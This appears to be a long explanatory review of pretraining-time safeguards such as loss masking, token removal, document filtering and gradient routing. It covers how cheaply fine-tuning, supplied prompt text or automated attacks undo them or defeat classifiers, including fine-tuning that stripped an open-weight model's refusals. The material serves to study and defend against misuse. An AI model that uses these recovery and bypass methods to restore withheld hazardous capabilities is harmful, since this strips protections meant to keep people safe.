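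A classifier decided which tokens were medical. To label its training data, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of 600 medical features, and then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of them. The classifier itself was a linear probe on small language models that read in both directions, because the words on either side of "virus" show whether it means a disease or a computer program. On web pages it had an F1 score of 0.894 out of 1. (F1 combines the share of medical tokens a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are right.)

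For each size, they trained one model on all the data, one with document filtering, one with loss masking and one with token removal. The token-removal model wasn't trained to predict its placeholders either.

### How far the models fell behind

To express the damage in one number, Rathi and Radford asked how much training a normal model would need to be equally bad at predicting medical text. If a filtered model used an amount of compute C_f, and an unfiltered model reaches the same medical loss with C_b, then

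slowdown = C_f ÷ C_b

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. When training data grow in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size, so the square root of the slowdown gives the equivalent difference in size. The token-removal model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model 84 times smaller, with about 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered model did about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million.

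The 7,000 figure is probably the less certain of the two. The largest model in the series used roughly 900 times as much compute as the smallest, so the researchers must have extrapolated the unfiltered curve below its smallest model to find a match.

The paper plots the slowdown for masking but doesn't give a number. It reports that token-level filtering, which includes masking, beat document filtering at every model size, so masking's slowdown at 1.8 billion parameters was more than 30-fold. All the slowdowns grew with model size.

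After some training on multiple-choice questions about other subjects, the largest filtered models all scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They scored about as well as the unfiltered model on other sciences and the humanities, though the two token-level methods slightly lowered biology scores.

The researchers then trained the models to chat and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade their answers to medical questions that people commonly search for. With token-level filtering, correct answers became at least ten times rarer. Answers to ordinary requests got very slightly worse.

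The paper includes answers to five randomly chosen questions. The masked model gave "bullying, peer pressure, and social media" as causes when asked how adults usually get botulism. It explained the difference between a cold and Covid in terms of temperatures below freezing, and described a blood clot in an artery as a type of infection. The unfiltered model's answers were mostly sensible.

These answers make it hard to argue that the masked model had usable medical knowledge and merely didn't display it. They also suggest that it hadn't understood much of what it read, since it could write "food" but didn't connect botulism with food. This is probably because medical words tend to come in long runs. If the words after "botulism" are also medical, the mask covers them too, leaving little unmasked text from which the model could learn what botulism is. Wang and colleagues' Reddit threads were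 better material for learning by reading because they mix abuse with ordinary sentences. Still, a model may know things that it can't express in a direct answer, so these failures alone don't show how much the masked model had learned.

### The recovery cost of masking

To measure that, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, until their loss on medical text matched the unfiltered model's. For each model they chose the settings that got there soonest. They also attacked a normally pretrained model that had gone through RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations on the forbidden subject. They give the results at 1.8 billion parameters as multiples of the tokens the RMU model needed:

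| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed (RMU = 1) | Relative to token removal |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1 | 0.08 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 | 0.12 |
| Loss masking | 3 | 0.23 |
| Token removal | 13 | 1 |

The removal model is the closest thing here to a never-exposed model, so the masking figure in the last column is an estimate of R:

R = 3 ÷ 13 ≈ 0.23

Because the multiples are rounded, the true ratio could be from about 0.19 to 0.28. On this evidence, reading medical text saved the masked model more than three quarters of the fine-tuning that a model without that experience needed, but the masked model still needed far more than a handful of examples.

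Some of the masked model's head start may come from its ability to read words like "catheter", which it had received as input throughout pretraining. Fine-tuning could build on whatever it had learned about them. The removal model had hardly ever received these words as input, so fine-tuning had to teach it to read them as well as write them.

RMU started with by far the highest loss on medical text, about three times the removal model's, but most of that disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models started with lower losses, which fell gradually. RMU was the easiest of the four safeguards to undo, although it would have looked like the strongest from the starting losses alone.

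This estimate comes from a single study, and a later study gives a reason to be cautious about it. Glarou and Jaggi repeated much of the set-up with models of up to 1.03 billion parameters, but did not test masking. At that size, removal took 2.2 times as many tokens to undo as document filtering, whereas Rathi and Radford's figures imply nearly nine times as many. If masking still took twice as many tokens to undo as document filtering under those conditions, R would be about 0.9. That calculation is speculative, but it shows how far R could move. The two studies used different optimisers, filter settings and model sizes, and neither explains the gap.

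### Why masking beat dropping the documents

The model that read the medical text took twice as long to recover as the one trained without the documents flagged as medical, because the document filter left a lot of medical text behind. According to the token classifier, only about 23% of the web pages contained no medical tokens, and 37% were more than a tenth medical. The document classifier flagged just 18% of pages, so at least 19% were more than a tenth medical and stayed in the training data. The document-filtered model was trained to write every medical word in those pages.

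Masking catches a medical sentence in a page about farming, which document filtering can miss. The document-filtered model is therefore a poor stand-in for one that never saw medical text. Using it as the comparison would give an R of 2, as though reading about medicine had made the subject harder to learn. Together, the two figures show that a little practice at writing about a subject can help a model more than a lot of reading about it.

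Document filtering also threw out as much harmless text as medical text, since the autoencoder labeled only half of the tokens in the flagged pages as medical. When Rathi and Radford varied the share of all tokens they filtered from 3% to 50%, token-level filtering could always reach the same medical loss as document filtering with less harm to the model's performance on biology.

Masking depends on accurate labels, however. The final classifier still disagreed with the autoencoder on about 11% of tokens, and when the researchers flipped some of its decisions at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate for errors by flagging more tokens. Masked models trained with a stricter threshold came closer to the ideal of predicting medical text poorly and general text well, though all their predictions got somewhat worse. Classifiers trained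 on sentence or document labels worked only slightly worse than those trained on token labels, which is encouraging for subjects that lack token-level labels.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) withheld virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp from models of 800 million parameters. When half of the training data was unlabelled and treated as safe, the models trained on filtered data predicted the withheld subjects as well as a normal model does after 85% of its training. Missing labels would weaken loss masking too.

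Their own method, GRAM, gives each sensitive subject a small extra module in the network. Labelled text on the subject mostly trains that module, and the developer deletes the module before release. Under the same conditions, GRAM brought the figure down to 60%. They suggest that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

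### What a matching loss leaves out

The recovery figures show when a model's loss on medical text matches that of a normal model, but a model can reach that loss while knowing less medicine than the normal model.

Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered model of 1.03 billion parameters caught up with the unfiltered model after training on 100,000 tokens of medical papers, about the length of a novel. That is too little text to learn medicine from, but enough to learn how the papers are written, including their abbreviations, standard phrases and reporting of statistics. The unfiltered model had trained on web pages and was not fine-tuned on the papers before the comparison, so the filtered model gained an advantage in style that could offset its ignorance of medicine. Rathi and Radford reduced this problem by removing unrelated tokens from their medical test text, but medical terms are also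 easier to predict for a model that has just trained on similar papers.

Another result from Glarou and Jaggi supports the same conclusion. Besides filtering, they trained some models against medical text, using gradient ascent at regular intervals during pretraining. They then continued the attack on their largest models, which had 1.03 billion parameters, to about 16 million tokens, or 0.08% of the pretraining data. By then every model had long since matched the normal model's loss on medical papers, but their medical knowledge still differed. The models trained against medical text gave the correct answers to medical test questions a lower probability than the models that had undergone only filtering did.

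Roland and colleagues' design avoided much of the problem. Their normal models had trained on the sensitive subjects in the same format as the test material, and all their models had trained on general scientific papers, so that format would explain less of any difference. They fine-tuned the filtered models on about 500,000 tokens of each withheld subject, five times the amount that Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model had needed to catch up. Even so, the larger the model, the less it caught up. Style probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, but it can't explain all of it, because the subjects differ too.

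PubMed papers teach medicine, so a model that improves after fine-tuning on them may be recovering something it learned from masked text or learning it for the first time. Dividing by the amount of fine-tuning the removal model needs corrects for this on average, but doesn't show which facts, if any, the masked model had stored. Deeb and Roger's test, which fine-tunes a model on some facts and asks it for others, would distinguish these cases, but nobody seems to have published such a test on a loss-masked model. The result could differ a lot between arbitrary facts and general skills, and a single R for "medicine" combines the two.

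Loss is also harder to interpret for masked models in particular. A masked model gives the masked words too low a probability in almost every context. Correcting that bias lowers the loss without adding any knowledge, and it probably takes little fine-tuning, so it may account for some of a masked model's early improvement. Testing the fine-tuned models on medical questions would have shown how much of the improvement was knowledge, but Rathi and Radford used such questions only on models they had not fine-tuned on medicine.

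### Did reading help the model recognise medicine?

Fine-tuning can restore a model's ability to write dangerous text more easily if the developer masked that text in training instead of removing it. Masking is supposed to leave the model with a better understanding of the text, but Rathi and Radford found little sign that it does.

Linear probes were trained on each model's activations to separate medical tokens from others, using about 2 million labelled tokens and trying every layer. The probes did only slightly worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew. A model trained on almost no medical text can therefore still be used to identify it, so a developer doesn't need to keep medical text in the training data for this task.

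In models of 61 million parameters, probes on the token-filtered models were substantially worse at separating neurology from infectious disease than probes on either the unfiltered or the document-filtered ones, even though reading medical text should help with this distinction. The document-filtered models had at least been trained to predict the medical passages that their filter missed. All of these were the smallest models in the study, and small models gained least from reading in other respects too, so a larger masked model might do better.

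Masking had no advantage in refusal training either. As the opening section described, the removal model learned to refuse medical questions far more reliably than the masked one. Rathi and Radford repeated the test with a single special token in place of a written refusal, in case the wording mattered. Removal again worked better, and masking did only as well as no filtering. For a whole specialist subject that a model should decline to discuss, removal was better on everything they measured except performance in neighbouring subjects, which both methods slightly reduced.

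### Leaving out dangerous biology

The strongest evidence that the effects of withholding data can last comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who studied a subject that developers worry about. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two entries from a list of suspicious terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A gentler filter sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which could restore them. Neither filter noticeably harmed the models' general abilities.

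The researchers tested the models on WMDP's biology questions. They had found that a model could score 46% just by choosing the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model never saw the options side by side.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining, which earlier attacks had usually broken within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those added safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models, as one would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

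The 305 million tokens are about 3,000 times the 100,000 used in Glarou and Jaggi's study. The two studies used different models and filters, and they also measured the success of fine-tuning differently. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specific facts, and a model can pick up the style of a scientific field long before it knows the answers.

The attack was cheap, however. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such fine-tuning run takes about 10 hours on a single modern chip and costs around 50 dollars. They estimate that reversing the filter would cost under 100 dollars if the attacker already has suitable text. So the computing is less of an obstacle than finding hundreds of millions of relevant tokens and knowing how to train on them.

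An attacker can also put the dangerous text in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that fine-tunes a model so that dangerous text no longer produces its usual activations, blocked these answers. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A loss-masked model would probably be at least as vulnerable to supplied text as a filtered one, because pretraining taught it to use such text to predict what comes next.

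### Viral proteins for under 80 dollars

Maiwald and colleagues also tested how well the effects of filtering last in their pairs of filtered and unfiltered protein models. These models have 8 million to 3 billion parameters and learn to fill in hidden parts of a protein sequence. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, nearly 5% of the sequences. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on viral proteins and checked at intervals whether these models had caught up with the unfiltered ones.

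They all did. The most expensive case, predicting viral sequences with the largest model, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. This excludes the cost of finding the sequences, which is low for proteins because most protein sequences are public.

The recovery here was more than a change of style. When the researchers gave a recovered model and an unfiltered one the same further training on measured mutation effects, the two performed almost equally well on viral proteins, while a model that was still filtered did clearly worse. The recovery also looks like real learning. When a narrower filter removed only some virus families, the models stayed about as good on the remaining ones. They had learned each family mainly from its own sequences and could not easily infer one from another, so an attacker had to supply the missing data.

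Fine-tuning on viral proteins made the models slightly worse at other proteins, but the loss was a small fraction of the gain on viral ones. That loss would hardly matter to an attacker who only wants the withheld ability.

### Does recovery get harder as models grow?

The studies seem to disagree about scale. Rathi and Radford report that larger filtered models need proportionally less fine-tuning to recover. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger ones need more, and note that this contradicts the earlier result. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study held fixed and what it counted:

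| Study | Model sizes | Pretraining data | What the researchers counted | As models grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 61M–1.8B | grow with the model | fine-tuning as a share of pretraining | falls |
| Glarou and Jaggi, document filtering | 113M–1.03B | grow with the model | fine-tuning tokens | 130,000 to 100,000 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, token removal | 113M–1.03B | grow with the model | fine-tuning tokens | 160,000 to 230,000 |
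| Roland and colleagues | 50M–5B | grow with the model | ability regained from 500,000 tokens | falls |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 8M–3B | the same for all | compute, and share of pretraining tokens | rises |

In the second row, the number of tokens needed to undo document filtering hardly changed, but the larger model had pretrained on about nine times as much text. As a share of pretraining, the number of tokens needed therefore fell to about a twelfth of the smaller model's share. Rathi and Radford's measure uses this share, so it can fall even when an attacker needs as many tokens as before, or more. In the protein study, every model trained on about 315 billion tokens, so the share could fall only if the number of fine-tuning tokens fell too.

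The smallest protein models also had almost nothing to recover. Removing viral proteins from the training data raised the loss on viral proteins by only 0.006 in the 8-million-parameter model, against 0.173 in the largest. A small model probably uses its limited capacity on patterns that all proteins share, and learns little that is specific to viruses. Roland and colleagues give the same explanation for language. They say a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning language in general, which a filtered model learns just as well, while a large model also learns the subject itself. Larger models learn faster from each step of fine-tuning, as Maiwald and colleagues had expected, but they had so much more loss to recover that this more than cancelled out their faster learning.

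Undoing the filter takes more compute in bigger models partly because they use more calculations per token. For the group of viral proteins that took longest to recover, it required 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of calculations) at 650 million parameters and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. But the larger model uses 4.1 times as many calculations per token. Dividing by that gives 3.4 to 5.9, which overlaps with the smaller model's range, so the larger model may not have needed any more text. For predicting the effects of mutations, the same correction gives about 1.2 to 1.7 for the larger model, compared with 0.6 to 1.2 for the smaller, so there it probably did need more.

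An attacker doesn't pay for pretraining, so the number of tokens needed for recovery and their total cost are better measures of protection than the share of pretraining they represent. Recovery from plain document filtering has taken few tokens and little money at every model size tested. Training against the subject during pretraining scaled much better in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, where recovery took 390,000 tokens in the smallest model and 2.09 million in the largest. The larger figure is still only 0.01% of that model's pretraining tokens.

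None of these results shows what happens in models hundreds of times larger. Rathi and Radford suspect that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a withheld subject from the few passages the classifier misses, or from a few examples in its prompt. With masking, a larger model may also learn more from text that it reads but isn't trained to write. If so, R would fall as models grew, even while learning the subject from scratch took more training. Rathi and Radford report their recovery multiples only for 1.8 billion parameters, and no later study has measured R in a larger model.

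## What may a developer claim for a safeguard built into pretraining?

A developer who masks the loss on dangerous text can reasonably claim that the model seldom writes such text in ordinary use. Little evidence supports stronger claims, and the only published measurement suggests that reading the text makes it easier for a model to learn to write it later. Whether this matters depends largely on who can retrain the model.

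### Four claims, from weak to strong

| Claim | Test that would support it | Has anyone run it on a comprehension-only model? |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't write the content in ordinary use | Many sampled replies to ordinary prompts and plain requests | Yes, for toxic text and medicine, in small models |
| It doesn't write the content when people try to jailbreak it | Attackers who adapt to the model's replies, with a stated number of attempts | No |
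| Nobody can cheaply fine-tune it to write the content | Recovery cost under the best attack the tester can find | Once, for medicine, with loss as the only measure |
| It helps a misuser no more than a never-exposed model would | The same attacks on both models, with similar costs and results | Only in part, and R was about 0.23 |

Wang and colleagues' toxicity tests support the claim about ordinary use. A developer should still sample many replies to each prompt, because greedy decoding produces only one reply per prompt.

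OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a suitable test for jailbreaks, in which automated attackers converse with the model and adapt to its answers. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Even a model that resisted 99.9% of attempts would pass a test of 1,000 with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, if the attempts were independent. OpenAI ran the test without the classifiers that guard the finished product, which is the right choice for a claim about the model itself. For a comprehension-only model, some prompts should also contain part of the dangerous material, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models made good use of such material.

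The claim about fine-tuning needs a figure that defines "cheaply". It is also separate from the comparison with a never-exposed model, since Maiwald and colleagues found that even a filtered model can be retrained with few resources.

A deeper problem with claiming that a comprehension-only model helps a misuser no more than a never-exposed one is that the developer wants it to understand dangerous text, and that understanding can itself help a misuser. Someone who has drafted a phishing email could ask the model what would give it away. In biology, finding mistakes is itself a hazardous skill. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested an OpenAI model for biological risk, and two of its four main benchmarks measured how well the model could find errors in laboratory protocols or troubleshoot experiments. So if masking works as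 intended, the developer can claim at most that reading dangerous text gave the model no head start in writing it. They would need another safeguard, such as refusal training, to stop the model from correcting a misuser's draft.

### Interfaces, fine-tuning services and open weights

When people can reach a model only through an app or an API, the claims about ordinary use and jailbreaks are the important ones, unless someone steals the weights. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic listed theft among the ways someone misusing a model might get lasting help from it, but considered this unlikely.

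A company that offers a fine-tuning service sees its customers' training data and can test the resulting model before anyone uses it. The recovery cost determines how much dangerous text an attacker has to get past the company. In the earlier example, the attacker needed 400 phishing emails for the comprehension-only model and 20,000 for the never-exposed one. Suppose the company's screening catches only 1% of phishing emails. An attacker who uploads four emails escapes notice 96% of the time. With 400 emails the chance is about 2%, and with 20,000 it is practically zero. A moderate recovery cost can therefore be useful even when R is low. This calculation assumes that the screen misses each email independently. That assumption fails if an attacker finds a disguise that always works, because they can then upload as many emails as they like.

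Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot screen how people use the model. O'Brien and colleagues argue that suppressing knowledge after training is plausibly effective only where the developer monitors all use of the model. A developer who publishes the weights therefore has to support the claim about fine-tuning.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends careful selection of pretraining data as one of the strongest defences for open-weight releases, because nobody can reactivate a capability that a model never learned. This reasoning fits filtering better than masking, since a masked model did learn something from the text. The framework also cautions that researchers don't yet know which training content leads to which capabilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists testing models under realistic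 tampering as an unsolved problem.

### How to test for a head start

To support the two strongest claims, a developer would have to pretrain at least three models from scratch: a normal one, a comprehension-only one and a never-exposed one. They should differ only in how training treats the high-risk tokens. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did something similar with pairs of models in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They took the filtered data from a larger pool, so that both models in a pair trained on the same number of examples.

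Real filters leak, so the tester should also plant invented facts in the high-risk text, such as made-up quantities in made-up procedures. The tester then fine-tunes each model on some of these facts and has it write out the others, as in the experiment with invented birthdays proposed earlier. Roland and colleagues and most others working on pretraining safeguards have not run this test. The tester should ask many questions, because a score of 25% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points on 40 questions and about 1.4 on 1,000.

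A single recovery figure can mislead, so the tester should score the models at many points during fine-tuning and plot the results against both data and compute. Among Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, the one trained against medical text needed about nine times as many tokens as the token-removal model to match the normal model's loss on medical papers. Yet by the end of a longer attack, the two were about equally good at medical questions. A developer who reported only the tokens needed to match the loss would have greatly overstated the first model's advantage.

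Loss also needs a correction, because masking makes the masked words too improbable in every context. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) had the same problem with a different method in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Before measuring loss, they trained an adjustment to the logits that raises or lowers each token's probability regardless of context. This keeps a few common words with extremely low probabilities from inflating the loss and making the model seem less capable than it is. The same adjustment would suit a loss-masked model.

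The tester should try several ways of bringing out the capability, choose the best settings for each model separately, and score each model by the attack that works best on it. Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning and found that fine-tuning on examples did very little for cybersecurity. Greenblatt and colleagues found the opposite with some password-locked models, which almost never produced a good answer for reinforcement learning to reward. The tester should also try long reasoning, examples in the prompt, and repeated sampling with a recogniser to pick the best result.

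Finally, the developer should publish both R and the costs used to calculate it. Even with an R of 0.3, most misusers could not afford retraining if recovery cost 2 million dollars.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have tested

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that filtering out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered a model's score on questions about hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's lead over guessing. The model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics or harmless science.

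If the model guessed whenever it didn't know, it knew about 12% of the answers before filtering and 8% after, so the drop of a third is only about four percentage points. Results from a model that knew so little can't show what filtering would do to a very capable one. The study supports only a modest claim about knowledge in ordinary use, and it leaves fine-tuning for later work.

Chen and colleagues tested classifiers on documents written by language models. Prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge each document gave the best F1 score, 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model got 0.94. They then used the small model to scan the whole corpus. When they added a second check by Sonnet, the filter became ineffective, and the filtered model even did slightly better on the hazardous questions. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the test documents. A classifier's score alone is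 therefore not enough to judge a filter or a mask.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who couldn't build such a model but had technical skill, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. In a process they call malicious fine-tuning, they first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% while preserving its other abilities. They then used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

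In biology, the fine-tuned model did one point better than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one of the company's four benchmarks and worse on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on tests by the non-profit SecureBio. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk, at which a model would meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers judged the fine-tuned model to be below "High" in both biology and cybersecurity.

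OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune those other models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them.

This is the best published example of testing an open-weight model against a well-funded attacker. But it measures how dangerous the model can become, not how much the pretraining safeguard contributed. A model could pass because it isn't very capable, and a more capable successor with the same safeguard could fail. To measure the safeguard's contribution, OpenAI would have needed two models for comparison, one never exposed to the dangerous text and one trained normally.

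The closest evidence in the study is a comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several other biology datasets, which it hadn't done for o4-mini. After both models had the same training to stop them refusing requests, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Wallace and colleagues conclude that reducing the data had no substantial effect, though they add that an attacker might also gain little by putting biology text back. The two models differ in other ways, and halving a dataset is much milder than removing it, so this is weak evidence about stricter methods.

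### What developers said in 2026

Rathi and Radford note that most leading companies do some basic filtering for safety, and the companies' reports confirm this in very general terms. OpenAI described "rigorous filtering" for GPT-5.6 to maintain quality and "mitigate potential risks". Its *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists "safety filtering before training" among the steps applied to public datasets. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card mentions "deduplication and classification", and Meta wrote in April that its protections begin with the data a model learns from. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for an older model, uses much the same wording.

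Outsiders can't tell from such phrases which subjects the companies filter, how strictly they filter them, or whether any company masks the loss on dangerous text instead of removing the text. Nor can they work out how much effort it would take to restore a model's ability to write such text.

The companies base their case for release mostly on safeguards added after pretraining. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) justifies releasing the model within the Meta AI service by how reliably it refuses hazardous requests in chemistry and biology. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) concludes that several layers of protection together reduce the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". Both claims are about a product that Meta controls, and neither shows what the weights alone could do if someone downloaded and retrained them.

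Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, for vetted partners who defend important software, have the same weights, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. The company kept this arrangement for the next version, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic keeps the capability in the weights on purpose, because some customers need it. A developer in that position has no use for a safeguard that withholds the capability from every copy of the model.

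### Putting the knowledge where it can be deleted

Gradient routing, a method from 2024, addresses this by letting the model learn the dangerous subject in a part of the network that the developer can remove. Shilov and colleagues' version, selective gradient masking, reserves a few of the network's units and treats each kind of text differently:

- On text labelled dangerous, the model predicts every token with the normal loss, but the training program sets the gradients of all the ordinary weights to zero. Only the reserved weights learn.
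- On text labelled safe, the program switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- On unlabelled text, everything is switched on and everything learns.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Despite the similar name, this method differs from loss masking because the complete model learns both to read and to write the dangerous text, and zeroing the weights is supposed to remove both abilities.

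Shilov and colleagues trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units in each layer. Then they fine-tuned the restricted models on an equal mix of biology and other articles until their loss on biology matched a normal model's:

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU (unlearning) | 13 million |
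| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The normal model read about 137 million tokens of biology in pretraining, or 3.7% of its 3.7 billion training tokens. An attacker had to supply two thirds as much biology. That amount is far above the 100,000 tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's study, perhaps partly because the normal model here had already learned the style of the test articles.

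Selective gradient masking was thus as hard to undo as the stricter filter. Nobody seems to have tested it side by side with loss masking, so this result doesn't show that it is the better method. Loss masking also did better than document filtering in Rathi and Radford's experiment, and fell short only of token removal.

The method's main advantage is that it tolerates missing labels, which loss masking does not. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. When they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, the finished model was as good at Spanish as a normal model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of that amount. As in Roland and colleagues' modular models, the removable part absorbed most of what the model learned from the unlabelled text. The share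 that leaked into the other weights shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. In the Wikipedia experiment, the method needed roughly 5% more compute to reach the same general ability.

Roland and colleagues' method, GRAM, adds separate modules instead of reserving existing units. In each layer, the output is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in)

where E₁ is the shared core, each other Eᵢ is a small module for one sensitive subject, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Text on virology always updates the virology module. In their main experiment it also updated the shared weights about half of the time, so the core did get some practice at predicting virology, though always with the module's help. With four modules, a single training run gives 16 combinations of subjects that a company could offer to different customers. Training a separate filtered model for each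 would cost far more.

After fine-tuning on about 500,000 tokens of a removed subject, the GRAM models regained about as much capability in it as the filtered models did, while the same training reversed most of the effect of an unlearning method. Roland and colleagues describe this amount of fine-tuning as a limited attack and expect more data to restore at least part of the capability, even in filtered models. They didn't measure how many tokens full recovery would take, so their results can't show that retraining takes a lot of data.

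The module also has to be deleted before anyone else gets the weights. Turning its contribution back up from zero to one restores the capability completely, so a thief who takes the full model from a company's servers gets the capability too. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation. Their largest model had 5 billion parameters. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends the technique to models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, but it adds the removable parts after pretraining, so it tests the removal of unwanted behaviour learned afterwards rather than knowledge from pretraining.

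### Should the model read the text at all?

The best argument for comprehension-only training is still that it improved recognition of abuse, as Wang and colleagues found with their probes. A chatbot with that understanding may also respond more sensibly than one that only receives a warning from another program.

A safeguard built into pretraining also puts some protection in the weights, which is valuable when outer layers such as classifiers fail. The Next Web, in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms for eleven months. About 50,000 people had access through those platforms. Classifiers can also fail while running. Anthropic built an automated attacker and compared it with people who had tried to defeat its biological-weapons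 classifiers for a reward. Within 24 to 48 hours, the attacker matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 combinations of question and classifier.

But these failures are an argument for any protection in the weights, and a model that never saw the dangerous text may offer more protection than one trained with loss masking. The developer can pair such a model with a separate, private recogniser. A developer who is able to use loss masking will already have one, because the method requires a classifier to find the high-risk tokens. Chen and colleagues' small classifier suggests that a recogniser needn't be expensive, though its score of 0.94 was on artificial documents.

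This pairing has a further advantage for open weights, because the recogniser stays with the developer. Anyone who downloads a comprehension-only model also gets a recogniser, which they could use to select or guide another model's output. But honest users can't moderate content with a never-exposed model, so they would have to rely on the developer's service or train a classifier themselves. Gradient routing allows a similar division, in which the developer keeps the complete model as a private recogniser and releases the reduced one.

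For specialist subjects such as hazardous biology, the pairing looks better on present evidence. Token removal was much harder to undo than masking, models trained that way could still support a good medical classifier, and a model that can't troubleshoot a dangerous protocol is safer than one that can. For abuse and fraud, the pairing is probably the worse choice. A never-exposed model could learn to write insults or scam emails from very little data, so withholding the text gives little protection, and the gain in recognition may matter more. A developer could check this by giving both systems the same abusive conversations and having people compare the replies. This test would take far less work than measuring how hard it is to recover the ability, because it requires no attack on either model.
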